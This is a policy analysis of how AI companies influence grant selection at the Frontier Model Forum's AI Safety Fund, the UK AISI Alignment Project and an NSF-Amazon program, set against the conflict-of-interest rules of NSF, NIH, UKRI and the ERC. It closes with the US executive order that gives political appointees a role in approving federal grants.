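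It seems most likely that Meridian's evaluators did most of the scoring and the Forum approved the final list, perhaps with changes, but this is a guess. The Forum could settle the question by saying when the evaluators finished and whether anybody changed their ranking afterwards.

AISF applicants went at least nine months without a final decision on projects that could last no more than a year, while developers were replacing the models those projects would study. OpenAI had promised its Fast Grants applicants an answer in four weeks. Meridian's collapse probably caused most of the AISF's delay, so the delay doesn't show that outside administrators are slow in general.

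The AI Safety Fund made eleven awards, averaging about $473,000, from over 100 proposals. Its success rate was at most 11 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for OpenAI's Fast Grants. With so few applications, the evaluators could read each one properly and had less need to rely on taste to choose among dozens of equally good candidates.

The grantees listed by the Frontier Model Forum included Apollo Research, which proposed monitors for AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and Morgan State University, which planned to compare people's cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. This full list is better than the scattered mentions that outsiders have to rely on for OpenAI's fifty grants.

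### A board of six companies

An executive director, Chris Meserole, leads the Forum, and a board of representatives from its member companies oversees him. The annual report lists six members:

- Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services
- Michael Sellitto, head of global affairs at Anthropic
- Owen Larter, who leads frontier policy and public affairs at Google DeepMind
- Polina Zvyagina, a director of AI policy and governance at Meta
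- Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer
- Sasha Baker, head of national security policy at OpenAI

Whether this board votes on grants has not been disclosed. It may leave those decisions to Meserole and his staff, as boards often do. But Meserole answers to the board, so after the handover either company executives or people who worked for them had final authority over the awards.

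Amazon and Meta gained oversight of the fund through the Forum's board, though neither is among the fund's published donors. The philanthropic donors, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations, have no board seats because those go to member companies. They may have kept some say through private agreements.

At least four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs, so their likely biases differ from a researcher's. A researcher on a panel might favour proposals that resemble her own papers, which was the worry about OpenAI's Superalignment team. A head of global affairs has no papers to defend and may not care which interpretability method wins, but he has a professional interest in how newspapers and governments interpret the results. If the board influenced the awards at all, it was probably because of this interest, which a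 recusal rule about co-authors and former students would not cover.

### Adding up the money

The published totals differ slightly. The donors announced "over $10 million" in October 2023, although the Packard Foundation had not yet formally committed its share, and they expected more contributions. The Forum still used "over $10 million" when it announced the open round's winners. In its annual report, it calls the AISF a $12 million initiative, but Meserole writes in the opening letter that the Forum allocated "more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund. The two rounds come to about $9.2 million.

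The different totals for the fund are easier to reconcile, since $12 million is over $10 million and later contributions could account for the rest. The $9.2 million in grants is at least $800,000 less than the allocations, which exceed $10 million. Meridian's fees for running the calls could explain the gap, as could grants outside the two rounds or money that the Forum has set aside but not yet awarded. None of the published figures separates grants from running costs.

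The Forum's accounts don't help either. The Forum reports operating revenue of $3 million for its 2025 financial year, which is less than the open round alone cost, so the grant money must be counted elsewhere.

If the fund did raise $12 million and had no costs, about $2.8 million would be left, enough for six more grants of the average size in the open round. If Meridian had kept 10 per cent of the total for its work (a hypothetical but not unusual share), about $1.6 million would be left, enough for three.

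Meserole's letter also uses the phrase "we allocated", which is a strange way for the Forum to describe grants that an independent administrator made, and Meridian was solely responsible for running the invited round. The wording may mean nothing, since organizations tend to claim credit generously in their annual reports. It would also fit with the Forum having been involved in the fund from the beginning.

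### Urgent bottlenecks

The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the AI Safety Fund's remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security. It has not disclosed who will identify the bottlenecks or whether there will be an open call for proposals.

The narrower the project, the more power its definer has over who gets the grant. In an open call on biosecurity, applicants propose their own questions and the evaluators choose among the proposals. If the Forum decides that it needs one particular test by the spring, only two teams may be qualified, so most of the choice is made before anyone applies. Such a grant resembles the contracts that agencies use to buy things for their own benefit. The test can still be useful to both the companies and the public, but calling the grant support for independent research would be misleading if the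 companies wrote the question.

The Forum is already funding a project along these lines with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The project is a large laboratory study of whether AI helps novices do expert biology. Participants attempt a multi-step procedure under Biosafety Level 2, the standard precautions for moderately hazardous microbes. One group can use a leading AI model that handles images as well as text, and the control group can use only the internet. If the group with AI does much better, that would be evidence that the model could help an amateur do something dangerous.

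It is unclear whether AISF money paid for the laboratory study. The Forum announced the study in the same post as the AISF's two finished benchmarks and gave the AISF's email address for questions. But in its annual report, the Forum distinguishes between support through the AISF and "direct funding to grantees", and the study could belong to the latter. The Forum did not explain in the announcement how it had picked the research team.

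The Forum gave more detail about publication. An independent advisory board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results first and determines whether and when they are published. Some such review is sensible, because publishing a guide to what AI can teach an amateur is dangerous. But the companies also have a stake in the results, since a finding of no effect would reassure their customers and regulators, and a large effect would alarm them. If the results came out late or not at all, an outsider could not tell whether the reason was security or commercial interest. The board's independence is supposed to remove this doubt, and it would do so better if the Forum had named the members in its announcement.

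### What the administrator kept apart

Before the handover, Meridian provided some separation between the companies and the grantees. It received the applications, published the criteria, answered questions and held at least some of the money. An executive at one of the companies who disliked a proposal could not reject it on her own, as a manager at OpenAI could have done with a Fast Grants application. She would have had to persuade Meridian or the advisers working with it, so other people would have known about her objection.

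The donors still had other ways to influence the selection of grantees. They set the main topic, could put experts on the committee, and may have suggested the first grantees. They were also Meridian's clients. An organisation with less work coming in has a reason to keep its existing clients happy, and it may favour proposals it knows a client prefers without being asked. No one has reported this kind of pressure at the AISF.

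Having four companies in the fund probably did as much to limit self-interested decisions as having an administrator. If an evaluator from Google wanted to reject a study because it might embarrass Google, evaluators from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI would have no reason to go along. This check fails when a study might embarrass all four, for example by showing that no company's safety training holds up in a long conversation, because they would all have the same reason to find it infeasible. The AISF did fund research into weaknesses common to many models, so the companies can't have blocked all such work. Finding out whether they blocked some of it would require seeing the roughly 90 rejected proposals, which neither Meridian nor the Forum has published.

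## Who decides when AI companies pay into a fund run by a government body?

The Alignment Project is a government program partly funded by companies. UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published the call, took the applications and organised the review. But the rules allow each funder to score applications, and the funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). All four also have seats on the Frontier Model Forum's board.

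### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Applicants had until 10 September to send an expression of interest, a short first application. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed them 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and timing, and 200 for the budget. They could also list their five most relevant publications or other outputs.

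UK AISI planned to announce the shortlist on 17 September, a week after the deadline. Reviewers could have read all of the more than 800 applications once in that time. At fifteen minutes per application, this takes about 200 hours, or half a working week for ten people. UK AISI has not disclosed how many people read each application or whether it kept to the date.

The research sponsors, who probably came from the UK AI Security Institute's own staff, read the applications first. On its page for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, the institute advertises that it has hired senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some of the people who cut 800 applications to 101 may have been former company employees. They no longer worked for those companies, but they may have kept their former employers' ideas about what good research looks like, and some may have kept shares.

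UK AISI told applicants that an application had to pass all five criteria, so a reader who found it weak on one could get it rejected. A proof in learning theory might fail on actionability, for example, because it's hard to explain in a short form who will use a theorem. UK AISI can't have applied this criterion very harshly, since it funded work in mathematics and learning theory.

The 101 shortlisted teams had about four weeks to write a full application with their sponsor's help. A panel would then make recommendations, and a "Selection Board Panel" would decide. When UK AISI announced the results, it referred instead to "expert reviewers and a moderation board". The moderation board may be the Selection Board Panel under another name, or a separate group that evened out the reviewers' scores. UK AISI does not name the members of any of these groups in its guidance or announcement, so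 applicants could not tell whether anyone from a donor company was among them.

The 60 winning projects came from eight countries, although applications came from 42. If the whole £27 million went to them, the average grant was £450,000.

### What the funders may do

UK AISI mentions the funders' right to score applications in its account of the final stage, after shortlisting. In its answers to applicants' questions, it added that "certain funders" might use "additional scoring methodologies", without identifying these funders or explaining what they would score.

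This rule has a harmless explanation. The coalition included venture capital investors, and a for-profit applicant could sell shares instead of receiving a grant. Investors would not buy shares in a start-up just because a government panel liked its research proposal. Public funders such as ARIA also have to account for how they spend their own budgets. The rule was probably written mainly for these backers, but it also applies to Anthropic and AWS, and UK AISI could have excluded them from it.

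Applicants also had to let "AISI and partners" process the data in their forms. They agreed to give the institute and the funders whatever they needed for due diligence (checks on an applicant's finances, legal status and risk of fraud), and both the institute and its partners reserved the right to remove applications over these checks. The data permission allowed companies to read proposals, but it doesn't show that any company did. The guidance has no option to apply without the companies' involvement, so a researcher who worried that a developer might copy her idea had a reason to hesitate.

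UK AISI told applicants in one sentence that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards. It did not define a conflict or say who would have to withdraw. A government department almost certainly has internal rules on this, but it is unclear whether UK AISI's promise covered scoring by the funders themselves. The published rules do not forbid a company's employees from scoring a proposal about their employer's models, or require anyone to report it if one does.

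### Did OpenAI's money influence the selection?

OpenAI joined the coalition in February 2026 with $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). OpenAI wrote that its money did not "influence the existing process" and only increased the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that the fund could support in the current round. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that joined at the same time, helps administer the grant.

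The dates mostly support OpenAI's account. Full applications were due on 15 October 2025, and UK AISI aimed to notify applicants of its decisions between 5 and 19 November. OpenAI announced its contribution on 19 February, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The government named the new backers and announced the 60 awards the next day in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If UK AISI kept to its timetable, the reviewers had finished three months before OpenAI's contribution became public.

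The reviewers may not have finished on time, though. The three months could have gone to slow paperwork, to ministers waiting to announce the news at the AI Impact Summit in India, or to UK AISI looking for more money. Donors also often agree on gifts privately well before announcing them. Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI has disclosed when they started talking.

OpenAI's statement also implies that some good projects would have gone unfunded without the new money. At an average grant of £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects and the later £12 million for about 27 more. OpenAI's share alone would cover about 12. These figures are rough because grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and the totals may include cloud credits, but nearly half of the 60 grants may have depended on the later money.

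It therefore matters who picked those extra projects. If UK AISI had ranked the shortlist and went further down it, OpenAI had no say in which projects to add. But OpenAI could instead have picked a dozen it liked from the vetted proposals, and its statement would still be literally true, because the existing process already let each funder review applications by its own criteria. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the natural reading of its statement is that it didn't. UK AISI could remove the doubt by confirming that it funded the projects in order of their scores.

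Anthropic and AWS backed the fund from its launch and were in the coalition while applicants wrote their proposals and reviewers scored them, so the dates can't settle whether they influenced the selection. UK AISI has not disclosed whether either company used its right to score. The fund's announcements don't give figures for Anthropic's or Microsoft's contributions. OpenAI is therefore the most transparent of the companies about its money, even though it had the least opportunity to influence the round.

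### Seven advisers

The UK AI Security Institute lists seven expert advisers, who "will guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. Five are professors: Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser, Zico Kolter, Andrea Lincoln and Marcelo Mattar. The other two are Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research organisation Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Levine is the only adviser listed as working for an AI developer, but Google is not among the fund's backers.

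It is unclear how much power the advisers have. In the launch announcement, quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board*, the government described the project as "guided by" the board, but by February 2026 it was using "led by". Neither the application guidance nor the answers to applicants give advisers any part in reviewing proposals. Most likely they comment on the research agenda and have no vote on grants, and "led" was probably a press officer's loose wording. Applicants could also expect help from researchers "drawn from our expert advisors", so some of the seven may have worked with the grantees afterwards.

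Kolter joined the board of OpenAI, now a donor to the fund, in August 2024, nearly a year before the Alignment Project announced him as an adviser, but both the institute and the government list him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. His board seat doesn't suggest that OpenAI arranged his appointment, since OpenAI was not yet a backer and a fund like this would want such a prominent machine learning researcher anyway. But as a director he has duties to OpenAI, which has an interest in which safety problems a government fund treats as urgent.

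Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the first 60 grants. UK AISI listed it first among three examples in its announcement. LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. Any panel might have funded this unusual idea from a very well-known scientist. If the advisers had no say over individual grants, Bengio did not need to withdraw from anything. UK AISI did not mention that he was an adviser when it announced the grant.

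UK AISI has not published a recusal rule for the advisers, and the usual kind would not suit them very well. Reviewers can recuse themselves from a friend's proposal, but an adviser who persuades the fund to prioritize, for example, mathematical proofs of safety affects hundreds of proposals at once, with no single decision to withdraw from. It would be easier to publish the advisers' other positions, which for Kolter would have added one line to a web page.

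### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

In 2019, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, started a program with Amazon on fairness in AI, which covers problems such as a system making more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. Each partner would commit up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. In its call for proposals, NSF (2019) planned to make six to nine awards of $750,000 to $1.25 million each in the first year.

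NSF wrote in the call that Amazon "will not play a role in the selection of proposals for award". In the Alignment Project's guidance, UK AISI made no such commitment about its donors.

Amazon did get its name in the program's title and its logo on the call for proposals. Each funded team had to send someone to two meetings a year, one in Washington and one in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. Proposals needed a separate section on "embedding innovation in real systems", and NSF would return unread any proposal that lacked one. NSF also suggested that applicants consider Amazon's own research awards.

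The program's stated goal was AI systems that are "readily accepted and deployed". NSF welcomed work on detecting bias and on the theoretical limits of fairness, but a researcher who wanted to show that companies should never deploy a certain kind of system would have had to present this as a contribution to the system's acceptance. NSF also expected the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science, so a lawyer or sociologist would usually have had to join someone else's project. NSF might have written the same call without Amazon, and the published text doesn't show which partner asked for what.

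Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, criticised such arrangements in *Nature* in May 2019. He accepted that companies' input was essential, but wrote that "they cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on how their systems affect society (quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI*, 2019). He wanted organisations working on fair AI to have public funding, peer review and transparency to civil society. According to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019), he also pointed to Facebook's investment in an AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich and to Google's abandoned ethics board.

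In an emailed reply to AIwire, NSF repeated that Amazon had no role in selection and said it expected the research to produce open-source tools, public datasets and widely accessible publications. Amazon's researchers could advise a project or host its students as interns only if the grantee asked or agreed, and Amazon did not want any information that grantees did not plan to share widely. The article includes no response from Amazon.

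Benkler objected to companies framing the questions, but NSF mostly replied that the company would not pick the winners. Where NSF did address framing, it treated the company's influence as an advantage, because partnerships bring "real-world" problems to university researchers. It made a similar argument in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, an awards announcement, which said that companies could apply the results quickly if researchers framed their questions around real data and systems. Benkler and NSF therefore largely agreed that a company partner affects which questions researchers ask, but disagreed about whether this is good.

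I'd expect the answer to depend on the subject.

Benkler's objection is strongest for research that judges the donor's own products. Amazon sells AI systems and could lose customers over a study of whether such systems treat people fairly, so it has a reason to prefer questions about how to improve them over questions about whether to sell them. The objection is weaker for much of what the Alignment Project funds. It is hard to see how Anthropic would gain by steering economists towards one model of incentives over another. Benkler's remedy also has a drawback, because a program funded only by the public might have been half the size.

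NSF announced awards through 2022 and has since archived the program. According to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, the budgets in its list of awards include only NSF's share, so the list doesn't show how much Amazon paid towards each grant.

Amazon had fewer formal rights over selection in the American program than AWS has in the British one:

| | Amazon in the NSF program | AWS in the Alignment Project |
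|---|---|---|
| Choosing grantees | No role | May review and score applications, like every funder |
| Contribution | Up to $10 million over three years | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Access to research information | Only what grantees intend to share widely | Applicants let the institute's partners process the data in their forms |
| Contact with grantees | Staff may advise or host interns if the grantee agrees | No published rule |
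| Publicity | Name in the program's title | Name in a list of backers |

### Influence without a vote

A company can influence what a public body funds without scoring proposals, most obviously through the choice of theme, as Benkler argued. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute asks how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try in the first place. Both questions are based on the assumption that companies will keep building more capable systems, which suits the donors. But most alignment researchers assume the same, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic or AWS helped write the questions. The institute also told applicants that it was open to innovative topics outside its list.

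AWS's cloud credits make large experiments cheaper but are of little use to someone proving theorems, so giving £5 million in credits rather than cash favours experimental work. The credits also bring researchers onto Amazon's platform. When the government announced the new backers, Capacity, a trade publication, reported that some people in the industry warned against relying too much on foreign technology giants, and it quoted the head of Civo, a British cloud provider. Civo competes with AWS and so has an interest in the matter, but that doesn't make the warning wrong. The institute also offers API credits, which pay for access to a company's models over the internet. A grantee who needs them depends on a developer even after selection.

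A donor could also leave. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund. If OpenAI disliked the list of grantees, it could decline to pay next time without objecting to any of them. A careful official who knows this might avoid funding a project that would annoy a large donor. The fund has some protection because it has 16 backers, only four of them large AI companies, so it could continue without any one backer.

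But the UK government has other reasons to stay on good terms with these companies. UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to job candidates, and that access depends on the developers' cooperation. The government also has a separate partnership with OpenAI and has used the company's technology to build a chatbot that advises small businesses on rules and support, according to OpenAI. A university or private foundation running the same fund would have less to lose from a quarrel. Nobody has reported a donor threatening to leave the Alignment Project, or the institute rejecting a proposal to please one.

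The second round would have been the first that OpenAI and Microsoft supported from the start, and so a better test of their influence. In February 2026, the government said that it would open that summer. By mid-August, UK AISI's website listed the fund as closed to applications and described a similar program in 2026 as "unlikely", without giving a reason, although the institute expected to run other academic grants. Staffing or public budgets may explain the change, and there is no sign that a donor caused it. But the website also says the whole £27 million was awarded in the first round, so a second round of that size would have needed new money, and the institute would probably have had to ask the same companies for some of it.

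## What conflict-of-interest rules bind reviewers at public science funders?

UK AISI dealt with conflicts of interest in one sentence of its guidance to applicants. Older public science funders publish long lists of forbidden ties, with time limits and sums of money. Four examples are NSF; the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research; UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which includes the UK's research councils; and the European Research Council (ERC), which gives EU money to individual scientists for projects they propose.

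These funders worry mainly about ties between a reviewer and an applicant, such as friendship, a shared employer or a recently co-authored paper. An AI company employee can have none of these ties and still have a stake in a proposal if her employer sells the model the applicant wants to test.

### Ties that keep a reviewer out

NSF requires each panelist to sign a conflict-of-interest form, last revised in January 2026, and NIH publishes guidance, updated in November 2026. The table compares their rules with UKRI's *Declaration of interests* and the European Research Council's *ERC Rules of submission and evaluation under Horizon Europe* (2024). The ERC column comes from the code of conduct for remote referees, the unpaid experts who score proposals without attending a panel. Paid panel members sign a separate contract with its own conflict provisions.

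| | NSF | NIH (grants) | UKRI | ERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job at the applicant's institution | Conflict, lasting 12 months after the reviewer leaves | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict; possible exclusion for 3 years after the reviewer leaves |
| Joint papers or projects | 48 months | 3 years | No fixed period | 5 years |
| Supervisor or student | No time limit (PhD only) | 10 years | 3 years | No time limit |
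| Money | Any shares, or an honorarium in the past 12 months | More than $10,000 in the past year | More than £5,000 a year in pay, or any shares in a company named in the application | No threshold |
| Who judges | Program officer | Scientific review officer | UKRI staff | Staff of the ERC's executive agency |
| Waiver | Possible, with ethics approval | No provision in the guidance | No formal waiver, but staff can choose how to manage a conflict | None for automatic exclusions |

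Public science funders differ on which relationships count as a conflict of interest. If a professor supervised an applicant's doctorate twelve years ago, NSF and the ERC would still bar her from reviewing his proposal, but NIH and UKRI would not bar her on that ground alone.

All four funders' rules cover family ties. NSF adds household members and business partners, and NIH treats a close relative's interests as the reviewer's own. The ERC is the strictest, because a referee whose spouse or sibling helped prepare a proposal can't assess it or any other proposal competing for the same part of the budget.

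NSF and NIH conflict rules also cover reviewers who are looking for a job. At NIH, a reviewer who recently interviewed at the applicant's university has a conflict. NSF applies a similar rule when the applicant's institution is considering the reviewer, or the reviewer's spouse or business partner, for a job. Such rules would matter in AI safety, where researchers often move between companies, universities and nonprofits.

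Some of these rules would have odd effects in AI. A developer's technical report on a new model can have hundreds of authors, some of whom later leave for universities. Read literally, NSF's rule on co-authors would give each author a conflict of interest with all the others for four years. NIH generally doesn't count papers with very long author lists, review articles or commentaries as creating a conflict.

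### How the rules work in a panel

UKRI first sends a reviewer the applicants' names and a summary of the application. If she knows of a conflict, she must decline to review the application. She must also report any interest that might bias her, and UKRI's staff decide whether it is an actual conflict, a perceived one or none. If a conflict emerges after she submits her review, UKRI labels the review "unusable" and leaves it out of the decision.

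Panels need more steps because members discuss applications they did not review themselves. The Medical Research Council, one of UKRI's councils, does not assign an application to a panellist with a known conflict, according to MRC's *Conflicts of interest*. At another council, the Science and Technology Facilities Council, staff brief the chair on any connections beforehand, and the chair asks members to declare conflicts at the start of the meeting, according to STFC's *Peer reviews*. A panellist with a conflict can't read the other reviewers' comments on the application and may have to leave while the panel discusses it.

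NIH has two levels of exclusion. A reviewer with an "out of the room" conflict can serve on the study section (NIH's name for a review panel) but can't read, score or hear the discussion of the application concerned. A reviewer with an "out of the meeting" conflict, such as standing to benefit directly from the grant, can't serve on the study section at all. For contracts, every conflict is an "out of the meeting" conflict.

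NIH reviewers must certify their conflicts before and after the meeting. They can't submit critiques or scores until they have completed the first form, according to NIH's *Pre-Meeting Conflict of Interest Certification*. NIH also sends a standing study section member's application to a different section, so that people who meet several times a year don't have to review one another's applications.

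A reviewer who leaves the room because of a conflict of interest can still affect the decision. The colleagues who stay know who left and that she will soon return, which could influence their judgment. Proposals also compete for the same money, so she could help a friend by giving his rivals low scores. The ERC's ban on assessing competing proposals addresses this second problem, but it means the agency needs more reviewers.

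### Confidentiality

All four funders treat proposals as confidential, which may be the most important protection for an applicant whose reviewer works for a company. An NSF panelist must not use what she learns for her own benefit or that of any other organisation. She can't show a proposal to a colleague or a doctoral student, or upload it to a generative AI tool that NSF has not approved. NIH forbids reviewers to share applications with anyone not officially involved in the review, and ERC referees must maintain confidentiality for five years after their last report.

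Confidentiality also makes the rules hard to check. NSF tells panelists not to reveal that they served on a particular panel, and NIH staff can't tell an applicant whether a given reviewer had a conflict. The ERC is more open, publishing the names of its panel members and a yearly list of its experts, though not who assessed which proposal. It can also hire independent observers to watch the panels, and prefers observers who don't know the field too closely, because those who do might form opinions about the proposals.

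### Keeping scores and decisions apart

At the ERC, at least three reviewers normally assess each proposal, and a panel then ranks the proposals by consensus or majority vote. The ERC's Scientific Council confirms the ranking, and an official at the executive agency awards the grants within the budget. If more money becomes available, the agency should fund proposals on the reserve list in ranked order. A published rule like this would have settled whether OpenAI had any say over the extra projects its money paid for in the Alignment Project.

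NIH's conflict rules help separate the scoring of applications from their later consideration. Study sections score applications before advisory councils consider them, and council members cannot serve on study sections. UKRI also expects its own people to declare interests, including the staff who run grant panels and senior decision-makers, according to its *Conflicts of interests*.

The ERC bars anyone on an EU advisory group that helped prepare the work programme in a related area from reviewing any proposal in the call. If the AI Safety Fund had copied this rule, company researchers who advised on the subject of a call could not have evaluated proposals for it.

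ERC referees also can't become involved in projects they have assessed. The same rule would bar any OpenAI researchers who had read Fast Grants applications from holding the office hours that the company planned for winners. One drawback of the rule is that a reviewer who liked a project may be the best person to advise it.

### Exceptions and penalties

NSF is the only one of the four that openly provides for waivers. A panelist who notices a conflict must stop work and call her program officer for instructions, and a waiver needs separate ethics approval. NSF's form does not explain what would justify a waiver, but the obvious case is a field so small that everyone qualified has some tie to the applicant. UKRI can consider "business needs" when deciding how to manage a conflict, which may lead to a similar result without a formal waiver. The ERC can choose whether to exclude someone who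 left the applicant's institution two years ago, but its code allows no exception for a current employee.

NSF has the most severe penalties. It treats panelists as "special government employees", even if they serve for only two days, and federal criminal law forbids them to work on a matter in which they or their employer has a financial interest. NSF treats misuse of a proposal as research misconduct and refers it to its Inspector General. The ERC can end a referee's appointment over a serious breach and has a standing committee for suspected misconduct. UKRI's guidance on conflicts lists only one penalty for reviewers, which is refusing to use the review, and NIH's lists none.

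Few panelists are likely to be prosecuted over a grant review, but the threat gives honest reviewers a good reason to call the program officer when they are unsure.

### Reviewers from industry

None of the four funders bans reviewers who work for companies. The ERC looks for professional experience in the "public or private sector" and, where appropriate, reports the balance between the two each year. Its referees must work in a personal capacity, not on behalf of any organisation. UKRI has a separate category for commercial conflicts. NSF and NIH have no special rules for industry. NSF's examples of employment are mostly academic, but its rules on employers apply equally to companies and universities.

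The funders differ much more over reviewers whose employer is not the applicant but could gain or lose from the decision. UKRI's rule is the broadest, because a reviewer has a conflict whenever they belong to an organisation that may benefit financially from the decision, even indirectly. The ERC excludes a referee who would benefit if a proposal "is accepted or rejected". The word "rejected" matters for AI companies, which may have more to gain from the rejection of an unfavourable study than from the success of a favourable one.

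Unless it grants a waiver, NSF bars a reviewer from a proposal when her employer has a financial interest in the outcome. The same applies to her consulting clients and to companies with which she is negotiating a job. What counts as the outcome is less clear. A developer rarely gains or loses money immediately when NSF funds a study of its model, but it might lose customers two years later if the study finds problems. The test under US ethics rules is generally whether the effect on the employer would be direct and predictable, and a lawyer could argue either way about a study with unknown results.

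NIH has the narrowest rules. Its *Reviewer Guidance on Conflict of Interest Assessment* applies the $10,000 limit only to money from the applicant's institution or its lead researchers, so a salary of any size from a third company does not count. That salary could be a conflict only under a general rule about appearances, which applies if a reasonable person who knew the facts could question the reviewer's impartiality.

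None of the rulebooks covers a reviewer who works for the donor, since taxpayers normally provide the money. A rule about financial interests might not cover such a reviewer either. Amazon had promised to contribute to NSF's program on fairness in AI whichever proposals won, so an Amazon employee on the panel could have argued that the choice did not affect the company's finances. NSF avoided the question by keeping Amazon out of the selection.

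### One researcher and three proposals

Suppose that an interpretability researcher works for a developer and owns shares in it. A public funder asks her to review three proposals from university researchers:

- The first comes from a former co-author. They published a paper together three and a half years ago and have not worked together since.
- The second would test her employer's newest model for dangerous capabilities, using the version that any customer can buy.
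- The third argues that an interpretability method her employer published, and which she helped to invent, gives misleading results.

The four rulebooks would probably treat her as follows:

| Proposal | NSF | NIH | UKRI | ERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former co-author | Conflict | No conflict on the listed grounds | She declares the tie and staff decide | Excluded |
| Test of her employer's model | Probably a conflict | Depends on the appearance rule | Conflict | Probably excluded, also from competing proposals |
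| Criticism of her employer's method | Probably free to review | Free to review unless she doubts her own objectivity | Arguably a conflict | Depends on whether she and the applicant are rivals |

The first proposal is the easiest to decide, because the answer depends only on how many months ago the paper appeared. If it had appeared two years ago, NIH would also have excluded her. This case also poses the least risk to the public, since the worst likely result is a grant for a slightly weaker project by somebody she likes.

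Her shares matter a good deal for the second proposal. UKRI considers it a conflict if a reviewer owns shares in a company named in the application, and a proposal to test a model has to name its maker. NSF's rule on shares covers any company involved "in any way" in a proposal, which may include the maker of the product the applicant wants to study. If the grant paid for access to the model, the developer would earn a little money from it directly.

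If the applicant had instead asked the developer to join the project and provide early access to an unreleased model, and the developer had a major role, all four funders would exclude the reviewer because she would be working for a participant in the proposal. The rules are therefore clearer when the company cooperates with a study than when an outsider tests its model without its help, even though the company probably has more to lose from the outsider's study.

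The third proposal involves her reputation more than her money. NIH does not generally regard work in the same scientific area as a conflict, and it relies on reviewers to tell the review officer if they doubt their own objectivity. Its policy for contracts also covers "prejudice, bias, or predisposition" (NIH 2014). UKRI counts a professional advantage from a particular outcome as a conflict, and the inventor of a method gains if a study that might discredit it goes unfunded.

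Only the ERC names scientific rivalry as an automatic ground for exclusion. But the rivalry must be with the applicant, and criticising a method does not make someone a rival of everyone who worked on it. A researcher who criticises a well-known method usually has a fair idea of who will object. When the ERC's work programme allows it, applicants can ask in advance to exclude particular people, and the agency may agree if it can still get the proposal evaluated. UKRI also lets applicants report possible conflicts.

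Excluding the inventor isn't obviously right, though. She may be the person best able to see that the critic has made a mistake, and a panel without her could fund a study based on that mistake. If her employer sold a product that used the method, the case for excluding her would be much stronger, and NSF's financial rules might also apply.

### Political appointees and federal grants

Public funders also have selectors with their own interests. On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025), which gives political appointees a role in approving federal grants.

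Each agency head must name at least one "senior appointee", who may be a presidential appointee, a non-career member of the Senior Executive Service or a political staff member known as a Schedule C employee. According to the National Law Review, no agency can publish a new funding announcement without an appointee's approval. The appointees also check whether discretionary awards, for which the agency chooses the recipients, fit the agency's priorities and the national interest. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) notes that this review covers renewals as well as new awards.

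Awards must advance the president's policy priorities "where applicable", Pierce reports in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* for the Association of American Medical Colleges. Agencies may still use peer review, but its recommendations are advisory. Appointees can't simply sign off on them or routinely defer to others, according to Venable's *How the Latest Executive Order Reshapes Federal Grant Making and Oversight* (2025).

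The order applies only to federal agencies, so it covers NSF and NIH but not UKRI, the ERC, OpenAI or the Frontier Model Forum. If NSF ran another program with a company, as it did with Amazon, an appointee would review both the call for proposals and the awards.

The administration defended the order partly by criticising past funding choices. The White House's *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* cites an unnamed study for its claim that more than a quarter of new NSF grants in 2024 went to diversity programs and other "far-left initiatives". Seger (2025), in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, written for a federation of biology societies, called the order an attempt to subvert peer review. Elected governments have a legitimate say in what public money is for, but it is less clear whether an appointee should decide on individual projects after experts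 have ranked them.

The conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers do little to prevent this. The criminal law on financial interests also binds appointees, but a preference for the president's policies is not a financial interest, and the order requires appointees to apply that preference. A company manager who chose grants to suit her employer's strategy would be in a similar position, though her employer would be unlikely to publish such an instruction.

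The White House has since tried to extend these powers. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, proposed adding political review to the general rules for federal grants. The change would give appointees more authority to override the agencies that manage the grants, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *New Trump Administration Rules on Federal Science Funding Could Make American Research*. In September, Congress barred OMB from finalising the rule through 11 December, according to The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026).

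Agencies may act before OMB does. More than 100 organisations told Congress in November that NSF and the Education Department had proposed similar rules of their own, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). The administration had also considered an order creating a board that could veto NIH grants, but withdrew the plan after several senators objected, according to Truthout's opinion article *Don’t Be Fooled*.

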